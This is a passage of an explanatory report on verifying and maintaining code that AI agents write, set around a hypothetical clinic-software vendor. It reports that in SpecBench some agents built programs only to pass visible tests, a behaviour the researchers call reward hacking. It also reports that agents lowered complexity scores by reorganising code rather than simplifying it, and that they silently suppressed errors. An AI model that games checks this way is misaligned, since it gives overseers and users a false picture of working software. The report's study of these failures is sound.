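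Unlike StrongDM, Martin made the agents pass his checks as they worked, and he didn't say that he hid any. He also stayed more involved than his statement suggests. Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码？* (2026) notes that he still reviewed the main acceptance procedures, which check whether a program does what its users need. The article contrasts him with Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, who had posted "I read the code" three weeks earlier. It also quotes the engineer Cindy Sridharan, who argues that people who don't know how their code works can't debug it. Hidden scenarios don't answer this objection, since a failed scenario shows that the refund was wrong but not where the mistake is, and StrongDM leaves the agents to find it.

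In August, Martin wrote that he barely looked at the code. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes his routine at the time, with agents diagnosing problems, fixing them and auditing the fixes. By mid-September Martin had given up much of the rest of his method. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents had improved so much that they no longer needed his harness, the system of constraints he had built around them, or perhaps needed only a very loose one. He didn't say that he had gone back to reading code, so the code seems to get less checking than before. Fowler complains that Martin's posts lack detail, and Martin doesn't report in them how many defects got through under either system.

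An experiment in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) gives Martin's second position some support. Agents built a small product-search service with and without a harness of detailed specifications and automatic feedback. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs either way, and the harness made each run nearly seven times as expensive. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in three of ten runs without the harness and all ten with it. Luna with the harness also cost a third less than Sol without it ($0.27 a run against $0.41).

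However, Jain could tell which runs had succeeded only because a separate set of 178 acceptance tests, which the harness couldn't consult, checked every finished service. The experiment is a reason to drop some of the checks that guide a strong agent as it works, but not the ones used to evaluate the result. It covered only one small service. Its finding that harnesses are sometimes a waste of money went against Jain's interests, since he founded Specmatic, which makes testing tools.

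### How much visible tests overstate success

The best measurements of the difference between visible and hidden tests come from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. The smallest was a program for reading a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest was the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. After the agents finished, the researchers ran hidden tests, which combined features that the visible tests had checked separately. They measured the gap between the two pass rates:

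gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passed 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 35 percentage points.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever it had built. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, still had average gaps of 43 to 48 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it would be a poor predictor of a particular program's gap.

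In the most common kind of failure, parts of a program work separately but not together. In one database program, agents wrote separate code for selecting records, joining tables and grouping results, and each part passed its own tests. The program failed when a single request needed all three, because the parts didn't share the necessary information. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. In the clinics' software, the waiting list and the refunds might each work, but a patient who got an appointment through the waiting list and then cancelled might not get a refund.

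Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, in which an agent achieves a high score without achieving the purpose behind it. That description fits the few programs built only to pass the tests, but not most of the failures. The hidden tests were also harder, so a programmer trying honestly could pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

The researchers checked this partly by letting agents see tests that combined features. The gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9. It grew by 25 points for a C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Some of the benefit of hidden tests therefore comes from testing realistic combinations, which a vendor could also do with visible tests. But with visible tests alone, the vendor couldn't have known which of these programs worked.

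The agents in these experiments built whole programs from scratch, using models that have since been surpassed. The clinic vendor's agents would mostly make 150-line changes to a working program, so the vendor's gaps should be smaller at first. But a year of such changes would add up to tens of thousands of lines per copy, and nobody has measured how the gap develops over a long series of small changes.

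Language models can also look for agents that satisfy a check without doing the task. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite one study in which language-model judges caught such agents better than hidden tests did, and another in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of cases. Hidden scenarios and AI reviewers may therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Four gaps and a contract

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) offers a more careful design than StrongDM's. It argues that a builder's own tests should never be enough evidence to release a program, and it distinguishes four gaps between what a customer wants and what the software does in use.

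| Gap | What differs | Example at the Leeds clinic | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the customer wants and what the specification says | The specification says "two days", but the clinic meant working days | A person approves what the vendor must demonstrate |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The specification says "two working days", but the program counts 48 hours | Independent testing |
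| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | No visible test includes a weekend | Checks that the builder can't see |
| Model | Assumptions about the outside world and actual conditions | Texts arrive an hour late, after the cancellation deadline | Monitoring in use |

Hiding the checks directly addresses only one of the four. If the specification mistakenly says "two days", a scenario an agent derives from it will contain the same mistake, however well the vendor hides the scenario.

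For the requirement gap, Sion and April propose a verification contract. A specification describes what the software must do, while the contract sets out what the vendor must demonstrate before releasing it. A person approves the contract before the builder starts work, so the builder can't adjust the claims to suit its code. Their example is a document storage service whose users may read only their own documents. The contract lists guarantees, such as that no request by one user ever returns another user's document. It also lists the evidence required, such as tests with long sequences of requests, and mutation testing in which the tests catch every fault planted in the access checks. Anything the specification leaves unclear is listed as an open question, such as whether an administrator may read every document.

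The contract for the Leeds refunds might guarantee that weekends never count as notice, require a test of a Saturday cancellation, and include the question of whether bank holidays count too. The clinic's manager could read this in a minute without understanding any code. A contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on how much code an agent writes to meet them.

A separate agent, the verifier, then tests the program in two phases. First it writes tests from the specification and the contract, without seeing the code. Then it reads the code and adds tests for any weaknesses it finds. It reports each failure to the builder as an example of what went wrong, but never shows the builder the test or suggests a repair. A verifier that made repairs would become a second builder, with its own work to defend. Finally, it lists what it has verified, what failed and what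 it couldn't check, and a person decides whether to release the program.

### The test with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested part of this design on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had models from Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family write the other two, so that the results wouldn't depend only on their own choices. Each service had a correct reference version and 14 to 17 planted faults, 46 in total. A small set of visible tests missed every fault, and a larger hidden set caught them all.

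Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, then acted as verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also acted as verifier, for comparison. The researchers published their two main predictions and analysis methods before the main experiment.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 |
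|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 |
| Fresh Claude, from the specification alone | 90.6% | 6 |
| Fresh Claude, from the specification and code | 93.7% | 6 |
| Fresh Claude, in both phases | 95.4% | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, in both phases | 85.1% | 0 |

(The last column gives the results after the researchers corrected a mistake in the program that ran the tests.)

The fresh verifier missed about 5% of the faults, compared with 15% for the builder. The difference came from faults in subtle combinations of features. In the payments service, for example, the builder made sure that retrying a payment from a new login wouldn't charge the user twice, but it never tested this. If a later change had broken that protection, the builder's tests would still have passed. This kind of failure matters to the clinic vendor because its agents would change each copy ten times a week.

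Most of the benefit came from working from the specification first. In the combined method, the tests from that phase made 27 detections that the later tests missed, while the later tests added 7. The first phase also exposed gaps in the documents specification, where Sion and April had deliberately left five points open. In most runs, the fresh Claude verifier asked about two of them when it worked from the specification first. It never did so when it saw the code from the start, perhaps because the code already implemented one reading of each point.

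### Why another company's model didn't help

GPT-5.5 detected no more faults than the builder, and it caught no planted fault more often than the fresh Claude verifier did. After the researchers corrected the mistake in their test program, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the builder (87% against 85%), but the Claude verifier rose to 96%.

Using a different model may still help. GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester than Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Sion and April point out that results from one pair of models can't separate the two explanations. GPT-5.5 also used about half as many tokens (the units of text that models process), so it may have tested less thoroughly.

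More importantly, the builder never misread the specification. The main reason to use another company's model as the verifier is that two copies of Claude might misread the same sentence in the same way, but all 15 finished services passed every hidden test, so GPT-5.5 had no shared misreading to catch. The experiment supports giving the verifier a fresh context, which costs little, but it doesn't show whether the vendor should also pay for a second model.

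### Why correct programs failed

In the researchers' first count, the combined Claude tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs from release, although all 15 were correct. Most of the errors came from the researchers' own software, which couldn't run tests written in a common format that repeats one test with different inputs, and counted them as failures. This mistake accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that seemed invalid.

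After that correction, the tests still blocked eight correct programs. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests really were wrong, but a single wrong test can block a release. If each test in a set of 100 had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of such sets would contain at least one wrong test. Most of the wrong tests required something the specification left open. When the researchers counted only tests that the reference version passed, the number of blocked programs fell to two. In both cases, the tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters it couldn't encode.

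The vendor wouldn't have a correct reference version of each clinic's program to use for this. It could let the builder dispute a test instead. In one run, the builder noticed that the failures came from how the tests were being run, said so, and left its code alone. No program became worse because of a wrong test. But a builder free to reject any test could also reject correct ones, so somebody would have to settle the disputes. If 2% of the vendor's 5,000 weekly changes led to a dispute, and each dispute took fifteen minutes to settle, the three reviewers would spend 25 of their 60 hours on them.

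The experiment is too small to show how well this would work for a large product. Most of the 46 faults were easy enough for every method to catch, so the main comparison rested on the other 12. In the equipment service, the builder and the fresh verifier found the same 14 of the 15 faults. Because the builder made no mistakes, Sion and April couldn't measure how often their method would stop a faulty program, which is its purpose. They also gave the verifiers specifications directly, so the verification contract remains untested.

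### Do the builder and the judge share blind spots?

In StrongDM's factory, models build the product and the replicas, play the users and judge the results. If they all misunderstand something in the same way, the satisfaction score could be high while the product is wrong. This is the common-mode failure that made four of the best AI reviewers miss the same 24 vulnerabilities. The judge may also be too generous. Sion and April cite research that found models tend to prefer their own work.

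The strength of the objection depends on where the expected result comes from. A judge that knows only the phrase "two days" has to interpret it and may choose 48 hours, as the builder did, but a judge with a scenario that says the clinic keeps the deposit in this case has little to interpret. The vendor doesn't need a model to judge such cases. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, has an agent write acceptance tests from the specification before it writes the code, then turn them into a script that gives the same verdict every time. Bouchery acknowledges that the verdict is only as good as the test. The builder can also see these tests, so the vendor would need to hide them too. The vendor could then use a model only for what a script can't judge, such as whether a message to an anxious patient is clear.

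Real users are the best source of information that the models don't already share. *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team that merged 931 changes in November 2026, up from 31 in April. The team builds Twill, a hiring marketplace (Cate, 2026, *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*). AI agents reviewed each change, which also had to pass a long series of automated tests. In August, when the new platform launched, the team still had to make eight urgent repairs, seven of them to fix defects. Cate says the users had found the team's blind spots. In November, with far more changes, only one urgent repair was for a defect.

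The team added a check whenever something went wrong, which probably explains much of the improvement, though surprises also normally become less frequent after a launch. Counting only urgent repairs misses defects that could wait and ones nobody noticed. Twill also has people approve database changes, inspect visual differences and test each release by hand, so its record isn't evidence for removing people altogether.

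Scenarios have another weakness, which independent models wouldn't fix. They check whether the program does what somebody asked, but may miss what else it does. An agent might add a feature that works perfectly but also copies patients' notes into a file that every employee can open. No scenario would fail unless somebody had thought to check for that file. A person or an AI reading the code change might well notice the copying.

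Seemann responds to such objections by pointing out that reading code was never foolproof. He argues that an automated process doesn't have to be perfect if it is better than the human one, though he doesn't claim that this has happened yet. That standard is fair, but testing it would require giving human reviewers and hidden scenarios the same faulty programs. Neither StrongDM nor Sion and April did this, and SpecBench compared hidden tests only with visible ones. Osmani's *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes that nobody has to read every line, but every change gets some kind of review and a person is responsible for the decision to release it. This seems a better choice for clinics until somebody compares human reviewers with hidden scenarios.

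### Who would write scenarios for 500 clinics?

The vendor could write the scenarios for the shared core once and run them against every copy, but each clinic's own rules would need scenarios too. If each clinic needed 20, the vendor would have to write 10,000. At ten minutes each, this would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 28 weeks of the three reviewers' time. After that, if each clinic requested one new rule a week, updating the scenarios at five minutes per rule would take 42 hours a week, leaving the reviewers 18 hours for everything else.

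Agents could write the scenarios much faster, working from each clinic's original request and not from the code. They could also look for cases where the request is unclear, and the clinic would decide what should happen in those cases. One new rule a week might produce two or three questions for each clinic, which is manageable for someone who knows how the clinic runs.

How the vendor asked would matter. A busy receptionist might approve "patients who cancel two days ahead get their deposit back" without thinking about weekends, much as a tired reviewer approves code that looks right. The vendor would learn more by describing the Saturday cancellation and asking whether the clinic keeps the £20. The receptionist would then supply the expected result instead of approving the agent's. Nobody seems to have tried this across hundreds of customers. Diffusion's *Build your company's software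 factory* (the firm appears to be McCarthy's) describes working with a small group of a customer's experts, but it is meant for large, complex companies, which can spare more time than a clinic.

The vendor would also have trouble keeping the scenarios hidden. Whenever one fails, the builder has to learn something about the failure to fix it. With ten changes a week to each copy, the agents might eventually learn most of a clinic's 20 scenarios from the failure reports, especially if the repository's history recorded why each repair was made. The vendor could reserve a few scenarios for occasional use and replace any that had failed several times, but each replacement would require asking the clinic another question.

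Running the scenarios would be easier, though not trivial. With 200 scenarios for the shared core and 20 for each clinic, testing all 5,000 weekly changes would take 1.1 million runs. At 5,000 runs an hour, that is 220 hours of testing, and a week has only 168. The vendor could run several tests at once or choose only the scenarios that a change might affect. The second option would take fewer runs, but a person or tool would have to identify which parts of each clinic's program depend on one another, and that gets harder as agents keep rewriting the programs.

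## What happens to a codebase as agents keep changing it?

Tests, reviews and hidden scenarios mostly check what a program does now, so a program can pass them all while its code becomes harder to change. At ten changes a week, agents would change about 78,000 lines a year in each clinic's copy, and each change would build on the code earlier agents left.

Decay is the loss of quality in one codebase as changes accumulate, a problem much older than AI. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) cites the software researcher Meir Lehman, who observed that systems grow more complex unless people keep working on their structure.

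### How code decays

The Leeds clinic's refund function began with one decision. Suppose the clinic then asks for exceptions for children, patients on payment plans and appointments the doctor moved. The quickest way to add each one is to put another `if` in the same function, and after twenty requests hardly anyone can follow the function.

Duplication causes a different problem. An agent that needs to count working days for the waiting list may write a new calculation because it didn't find the one in the refund code. When the clinic adds a holiday, somebody has to update both calculations.

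Agents may also suppress errors instead of handling them:

```python
try:
    send_text(patient, message)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If the text service fails, the program carries on as if nothing had happened. Patients don't hear about their appointments, and the vendor may not find out until one of them complains.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes when agents repeatedly extend their own work. It has 36 problems of three to eight steps each, with 196 steps in total. One problem asks for a code search tool that at first only has to find text in Python files. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite when the other languages are added.

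At each step, the agent gets the new requirements and the code from the previous step, but not the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design. It never sees the tests or their results.

The first of the two quality scores, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each `if` adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with the function's length:

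mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160, and the small ones have 4 × 4 = 16 each, or 160 together. Erosion is 160/320, or 0.5. If an agent adds 21 lines and four decisions to the large function, its mass rises to 20 × 11 = 220 and erosion to 0.58.

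The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as naming a value that the program uses only once.

The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6. No model completed any problem without failing at least one test. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of steps fully correct. The standard is harsh because each step repeats the tests from earlier steps, so one early mistake can make every later step fail.

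Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven command options with nearly identical pairs of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function. Across all the problems, agents passed the tests of main features at 64.6% of first steps but 35.5% of last steps, while the cost per step more than doubled. Code decay isn't necessarily the cause, because later requirements may have been harder.

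For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't equivalent. Each agent step added a whole new set of requirements, while a human project's step was the interval between two randomly chosen changes in its history.

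Agents instructed to avoid sloppy code started with better code, but in most cases it still deteriorated. The instructions lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct steps also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* that includes results for later models. The table compares some of these models with GPT-5.5 and the human projects.

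| Model and effort setting | Steps fully correct | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

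Newer models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting is below the human average for verbosity. But newer models still concentrate complexity in a few functions. Higher effort seems to reduce this, though it raised the cost of Opus 5.5 from $0.99 per step at medium to $4.17 at extra high.

### Telling agents about complexity as they work

A much cheaper remedy removes nearly all the erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the code after every turn in which an agent changed it. They then sent the agent a list of the changed functions whose complexity exceeded 6, with general advice on simplifying them. For comparison, other agents got only the advice.

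On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with the advice alone and almost zero with the list. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash improved in the same way. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the advice alone was enough, reducing erosion from about 0.43 to 0.05.

Agents could lower the score by splitting a large function into pieces without making the program simpler. To check for this, the researchers took functions that the program used only once and merged them back into the code that called them. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The agents had therefore mostly reorganised the code, although they also reduced the total number of branches by 14% to 21%. The reorganising may still help people, because in 17 of the 20 largest improvements that the researchers read, the agent had divided the code into named parts that could be tested separately.

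Reports on complexity and test coverage together had no clear effect on correctness. On SlopCodeBench, correctness fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points (95% interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1), and another analysis suggested a small real loss. Reports on test coverage alone worsened erosion for three of the four models, so a vendor that asked only for better-tested code might get code that is more tangled.

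Chapados and colleagues also had agents update established projects to their next release, which is closer to the clinic vendor's work than writing a program from scratch. Erosion in these projects averaged 0.33 at the start. Even with advice alone, one update changed it by less than 0.001 on average for every model. Agents may do little harm in any one update to a large program. But the vendor's copies would be smaller, and each would get 520 changes a year.

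### Projects that adopted agents

Records from working projects cover longer periods. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, using similar projects as controls. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's average effects as about 39% more complexity and 18% more warnings from automatic code checkers.

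They then divided the projects by whether the repository contained instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, complexity rose by 53% without instructions and by 27% with them. Faster growth doesn't easily explain the larger rise, since monthly output of code increased less in the projects without instructions (48%, against 69% in those with them).

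Teams that write instructions may also be more careful in other ways, or use better models, so we can't conclude that a few pages of instructions halve the damage. Fewer than 4% of the projects in this group had any such file before the month in which they adopted agents, so some teams may have written one in response to problems. The researchers offer the result as a hypothesis. The files take little enough effort to be worth writing anyway, though SlopCodeBench suggests that a vendor should check whether they make agents' code less correct.

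### GitClear's 623 million changes

The largest set of records comes from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring programmers' work. In June 2026, it and GitKraken, another maker of programming tools, published an analysis of 623 million code changes made since 2023. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives these results:

- Duplication, meaning repeated blocks of at least five lines, rose by 81%.
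- Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring and reuse, fell by 70%.
- Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%.
- Code that hides errors became 47% more common.

These findings match the ways code decays, but they compare one year with another, not AI-written code with human-written code from the same teams. AI assisted only about a quarter of the commits (recorded sets of changes). If people had refactored as much as before in the rest, refactoring should have fallen by about 25% at most, even if the AI-assisted commits contained none. So either people also refactored less, AI-assisted commits are much larger than others, or GitClear's count misses a lot of AI use.

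The trend also started before coding agents were common. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* reports that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. The data are good evidence that programmers now maintain old code less, but they don't show how much of the change AI caused. Comparing heavy and light users of AI wouldn't show this either, because the two groups differ in other ways. GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* notes that senior engineers and start-ups often adopt AI first. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication had not risen as much lately.

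### Does messy code make agents fail?

Decay would matter less if agents could work in messy code as well as in clean code. Trivedi and Schmitt tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), using six pairs of programs that behaved identically, with one program in each pair having much messier code. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on the cleaner version and ten times on the messier one. It succeeded about equally often on both. On the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells a tool for finding messy code and would presumably have preferred agents to fail more often on the messier versions.

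Similarly, SlopCodeBench found almost no correlation (−0.02) between erosion at one step and success at the next. Program size was a better predictor, correlating at −0.21 with success and 0.50 with cost. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, removing nearly all the erosion didn't make agents' code more correct.

CodeScene's *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026) reports that the risk of defects is at least 30% higher when AI tools work on code that CodeScene's own product rates as unhealthy. Two of the company's staff wrote the underlying study. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports that some programmers, including the technology chief of Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, blame AI for bloated code that slows later work.

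So far, decay seems to make agents' work more expensive without making it fail much more often. But the programs in SlopCodeBench are small, and its longest problems have eight steps. The vendor's agents would make more changes than that to one clinic's copy in a week, and decay could have a larger effect after several hundred changes.

### What the team can no longer explain

Decay in the code may cause problems for people sooner than for agents. During an outage, the vendor's staff need to know which records to trust, what they can safely switch off, and whether undoing the last change would lose data. A team that has never read the code has to work this out while patients wait, whereas someone who has worked on the program for years may already know it.

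Proof, a document editor made by the company Every, shows how bad this can get. Users created more than 4,000 documents after launch, but repeated crashes left people unable to access their work. According to Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), several parts of the program could each change what counted as the current document, including database records, repair routines and the live editing session. Documents were duplicated or became inconsistent. If someone repaired one copy of a document, another part of the program could easily have overwritten it. When Every later asked agents for a new design, it described the code as "vibecoded slop", meaning that people had let AI write it without much scrutiny, and complained of "tons and tons of unrelated issues".

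Some of the missing knowledge was never in the code. *Beyond the 'Diff'* warns that old programs often contain ugly logic, such as a delay or a seemingly redundant check, that guards against a rare fault nobody wrote down. Suppose the clinics' program waits two seconds between text messages because the text service drops messages that arrive faster. An agent tidying the code might remove the wait, and the tests would still pass if the vendor's replica of the text service didn't drop messages in the same way. On the next busy Monday, some patients would get no reminder, and nobody could find the reason for the wait by reading the new code.

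BlueOptima's *What Is AI Technical Debt, and How Do You Measure It?* reports that incidents took a median of 65.2 hours to resolve in the least maintainable quarter of code and 1.7 hours in the most maintainable quarter. This is a rough guide to how much poor maintainability slows repairs, because BlueOptima sells software for measuring code, and the least maintainable code may also belong to the oldest and most complicated systems, where any failure takes longer to fix. None of these studies measured how well programmers still understood their own systems, so the evidence for a loss of understanding relies more on argument and individual cases than the evidence for growing complexity does.

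### Could agents explain the code, or replace it?

Second Thoughts' *Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development* argues that it need not matter much if nobody knows how a program works or if its code becomes unmaintainable, because an agent can analyse the program on demand or rewrite it from scratch. The argument is meant for small programs for one person or team, and the essay acknowledges that agents struggle with large ones.

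The case for rewriting has become much stronger. Every gave agents a fixed copy of Proof's code and had them design and then build a new version. Graders scored the results out of 100 for simplicity, correctness and whether they kept the lessons of past failures. Two senior engineers who did the same job scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Claude Fable 5 scored 91. Fable 5's result is impressive, but the exact scores mean little because Every published one run per model and gave the models different follow-up instructions.

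The agents in this test had notes about a past outage. A clinic's copy might have no record of why the program waits two seconds, and a rewrite would then lose the wait just as a tidy-up would. If the vendor replaced each copy once a year, its three reviewers would also have to approve about ten new programs a week. Each can read carefully for only 20 hours a week, so they would have about six hours per program and no time left for ordinary changes. A fair test would rewrite several old programs without notes about past outages, run each new version beside the original on the same real requests, and count the differences that users would care about.

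When asked, an agent can probably explain reliably what code does, since it can read and run it, but explaining why the code was written that way is harder. Researchers could test both kinds of explanation by staging outages in programs that agents had written and comparing how quickly two teams recovered, one that knew the code and one that could only ask an agent.

McCarthy makes the bolder claim that in StrongDM's factory, correctness now compounds over long runs, whereas errors used to. SlopCodeBench doesn't refute this, because its agents got no feedback from hidden tests, while StrongDM's revise their programs until the scenarios pass. But McCarthy published no defect figures to support the claim. To test it, researchers could have an agent build a program through several hundred requirements, with feedback like StrongDM's. At intervals, they would give the same new requirement to one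 agent working in that program and another working in a clean version with identical behaviour. If McCarthy is right, the first agent should succeed at least as often, and the cost of each change shouldn't keep rising.

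## Can one fix reach every customer's copy?

Divergence is the growing difference between customer copies that began as the same code, whereas decay happens within one codebase. Even if every copy is in good condition, divergence can prevent a fix written for one copy from working in another.

Suppose the clinics' patients can view an appointment by following a link that ends in the appointment's number. The program checks that the patient has logged in, but not that the appointment is theirs. Anyone who changes the number can read about somebody else's appointment. The vendor fixes the original program by adding two lines:

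```python
def show_appointment(user, number):
    appointment = find_appointment(number)
    if appointment.patient != user:    # the fix
        raise NotAllowed()
    return appointment
```

Adding these lines to an unchanged copy takes seconds. In the Leeds clinic's copy, though, an agent has renamed the function and moved it to another file. The York clinic lets parents manage their children's appointments, so the new check would lock those parents out. In a Hull clinic's copy, an agent has reused the faulty code in a new page for group classes, and that page needs the same repair.

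The vendor has to find the affected copies, check whether each one still has the flaw, adapt the fix, test it against each clinic's rules, deploy it and confirm that it worked. It also has to act quickly, because an attacker who sees the fix can work out the flaw and try to exploit it at clinics that still have it.

### Forks that people maintain

No research has followed a fix through hundreds of copies that agents customised, so the closest evidence comes from forks that people made. Researchers call copying a program and then developing the copy separately "clone-and-own". *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) presents a tool that shows which fixes in one version of a program are missing from a related version. The tool uses results from PaReco, an earlier tool that searches related projects for the faulty code that a bug fix replaced. PaReco has found thousands of these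 missing fixes.

Many missed patches may be harmless. Delgado Cervantes and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn's version of Apache Kafka, a system for passing streams of data between programs. LinkedIn's version still had a method that the original project had deleted to simplify its code. Keeping the method could make maintenance harder, but it isn't a security hole. The thousands of missed patches are better evidence that long-lived forks rarely exchange changes than that the forks are dangerous.

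When fixes do reach a fork, they often arrive late. Neovim is a fork of the text editor Vim, and more than half of the Vim patches it adopted took over six months to get there, according to research cited in *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2026), in *Did You Forkget It?*, looked for known vulnerabilities that forks had never repaired. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, gives each recorded change, or commit, an identifier, and a fork keeps the identifiers of the commits it shares with the original. If a public database lists the commit that introduced a flaw and the commit that fixed it, any version that contains the first but not the second may be vulnerable. The researchers applied this rule to an archive of more than five billion commits. Starting from 7,162 projects, they found 2.2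 million forks with potentially vulnerable commits in their history, and 1.7 million whose latest code still seemed to lack a fix.

Most of these forks are probably abandoned or personal copies, so the researchers narrowed the list to popular, active forks and serious vulnerabilities. This left 195 fork-vulnerability pairs, which one researcher checked by hand. The fix was missing in 135 cases, and in the other 60 the fork had an equivalent repair that the search hadn't detected. Maintainers replied about 13 cases and confirmed nine. Most of those who replied acknowledged the problem but lacked the people to deal with it.

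The 135 cases don't show how vulnerable a typical fork is, because one fork accounted for 100 of the 195 combinations. The researchers also didn't try to exploit the flaw; they only checked whether the fix was missing.

### Does the flaw survive in changed code?

From the commit history, the vendor could identify which copies began with the appointment flaw, but not find the second instance in Hull's copy or learn whether an agent had removed the flaw from another copy while rewriting the function for some other reason.

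Rewriting code can fix bugs by accident. In *PatchyBFT*, Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026) had language models rewrite three pieces of code with known bugs, without mentioning the bugs, and all three bugs disappeared. They wanted versions of a program that wouldn't all share one flaw. Differences between copies might protect some clinics in the same way, because an attack that works on one copy could fail on another. But the systems that Vogel and colleagues studied keep working as long as only a minority of versions fail, whereas the vendor has to protect every clinic's patients. The researchers also consider it an open question whether versions written by different models fail independently.

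A person or a tool therefore has to examine each copy's code. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that first searches for functions resembling a known vulnerable one, even if the names and layout have changed. It then uses Claude Sonnet 4 to check whether each possible match still has the flaw, given the vulnerable function and its repaired version. In a test on ten popular projects, the tool found 127 real cases and raised 98 false alarms. The older tools found at most 18 real cases each.

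The model had difficulty recognising flaws that needed only a small repair. In one false alarm, the original fix had changed the type of a data structure. The model apparently missed the significance of this change and described a plausible but different problem in how the function read a list. The vendor's appointment fix is also small, at only two lines, but its purpose is easier to state.

Bui and colleagues also proposed 400 fixes to 284 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 75, closed 89 and didn't answer the other 236. Most of the closed proposals concerned real copies of vulnerable code, but in functions that the project never used, and some maintainers preferred to write their own repair, so the 19% merged shouldn't be read as a success rate. Fifteen of the discoveries led to new entries in the public list of vulnerabilities.

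### Would a vendor do better?

In some ways, the vendor's problem is easier than the evidence from open source suggests. Open-source forks have different owners, who may not hear about a fix or have time to apply it. The vendor can list all its copies, search them all at once and repair them without asking separate maintainers for permission.

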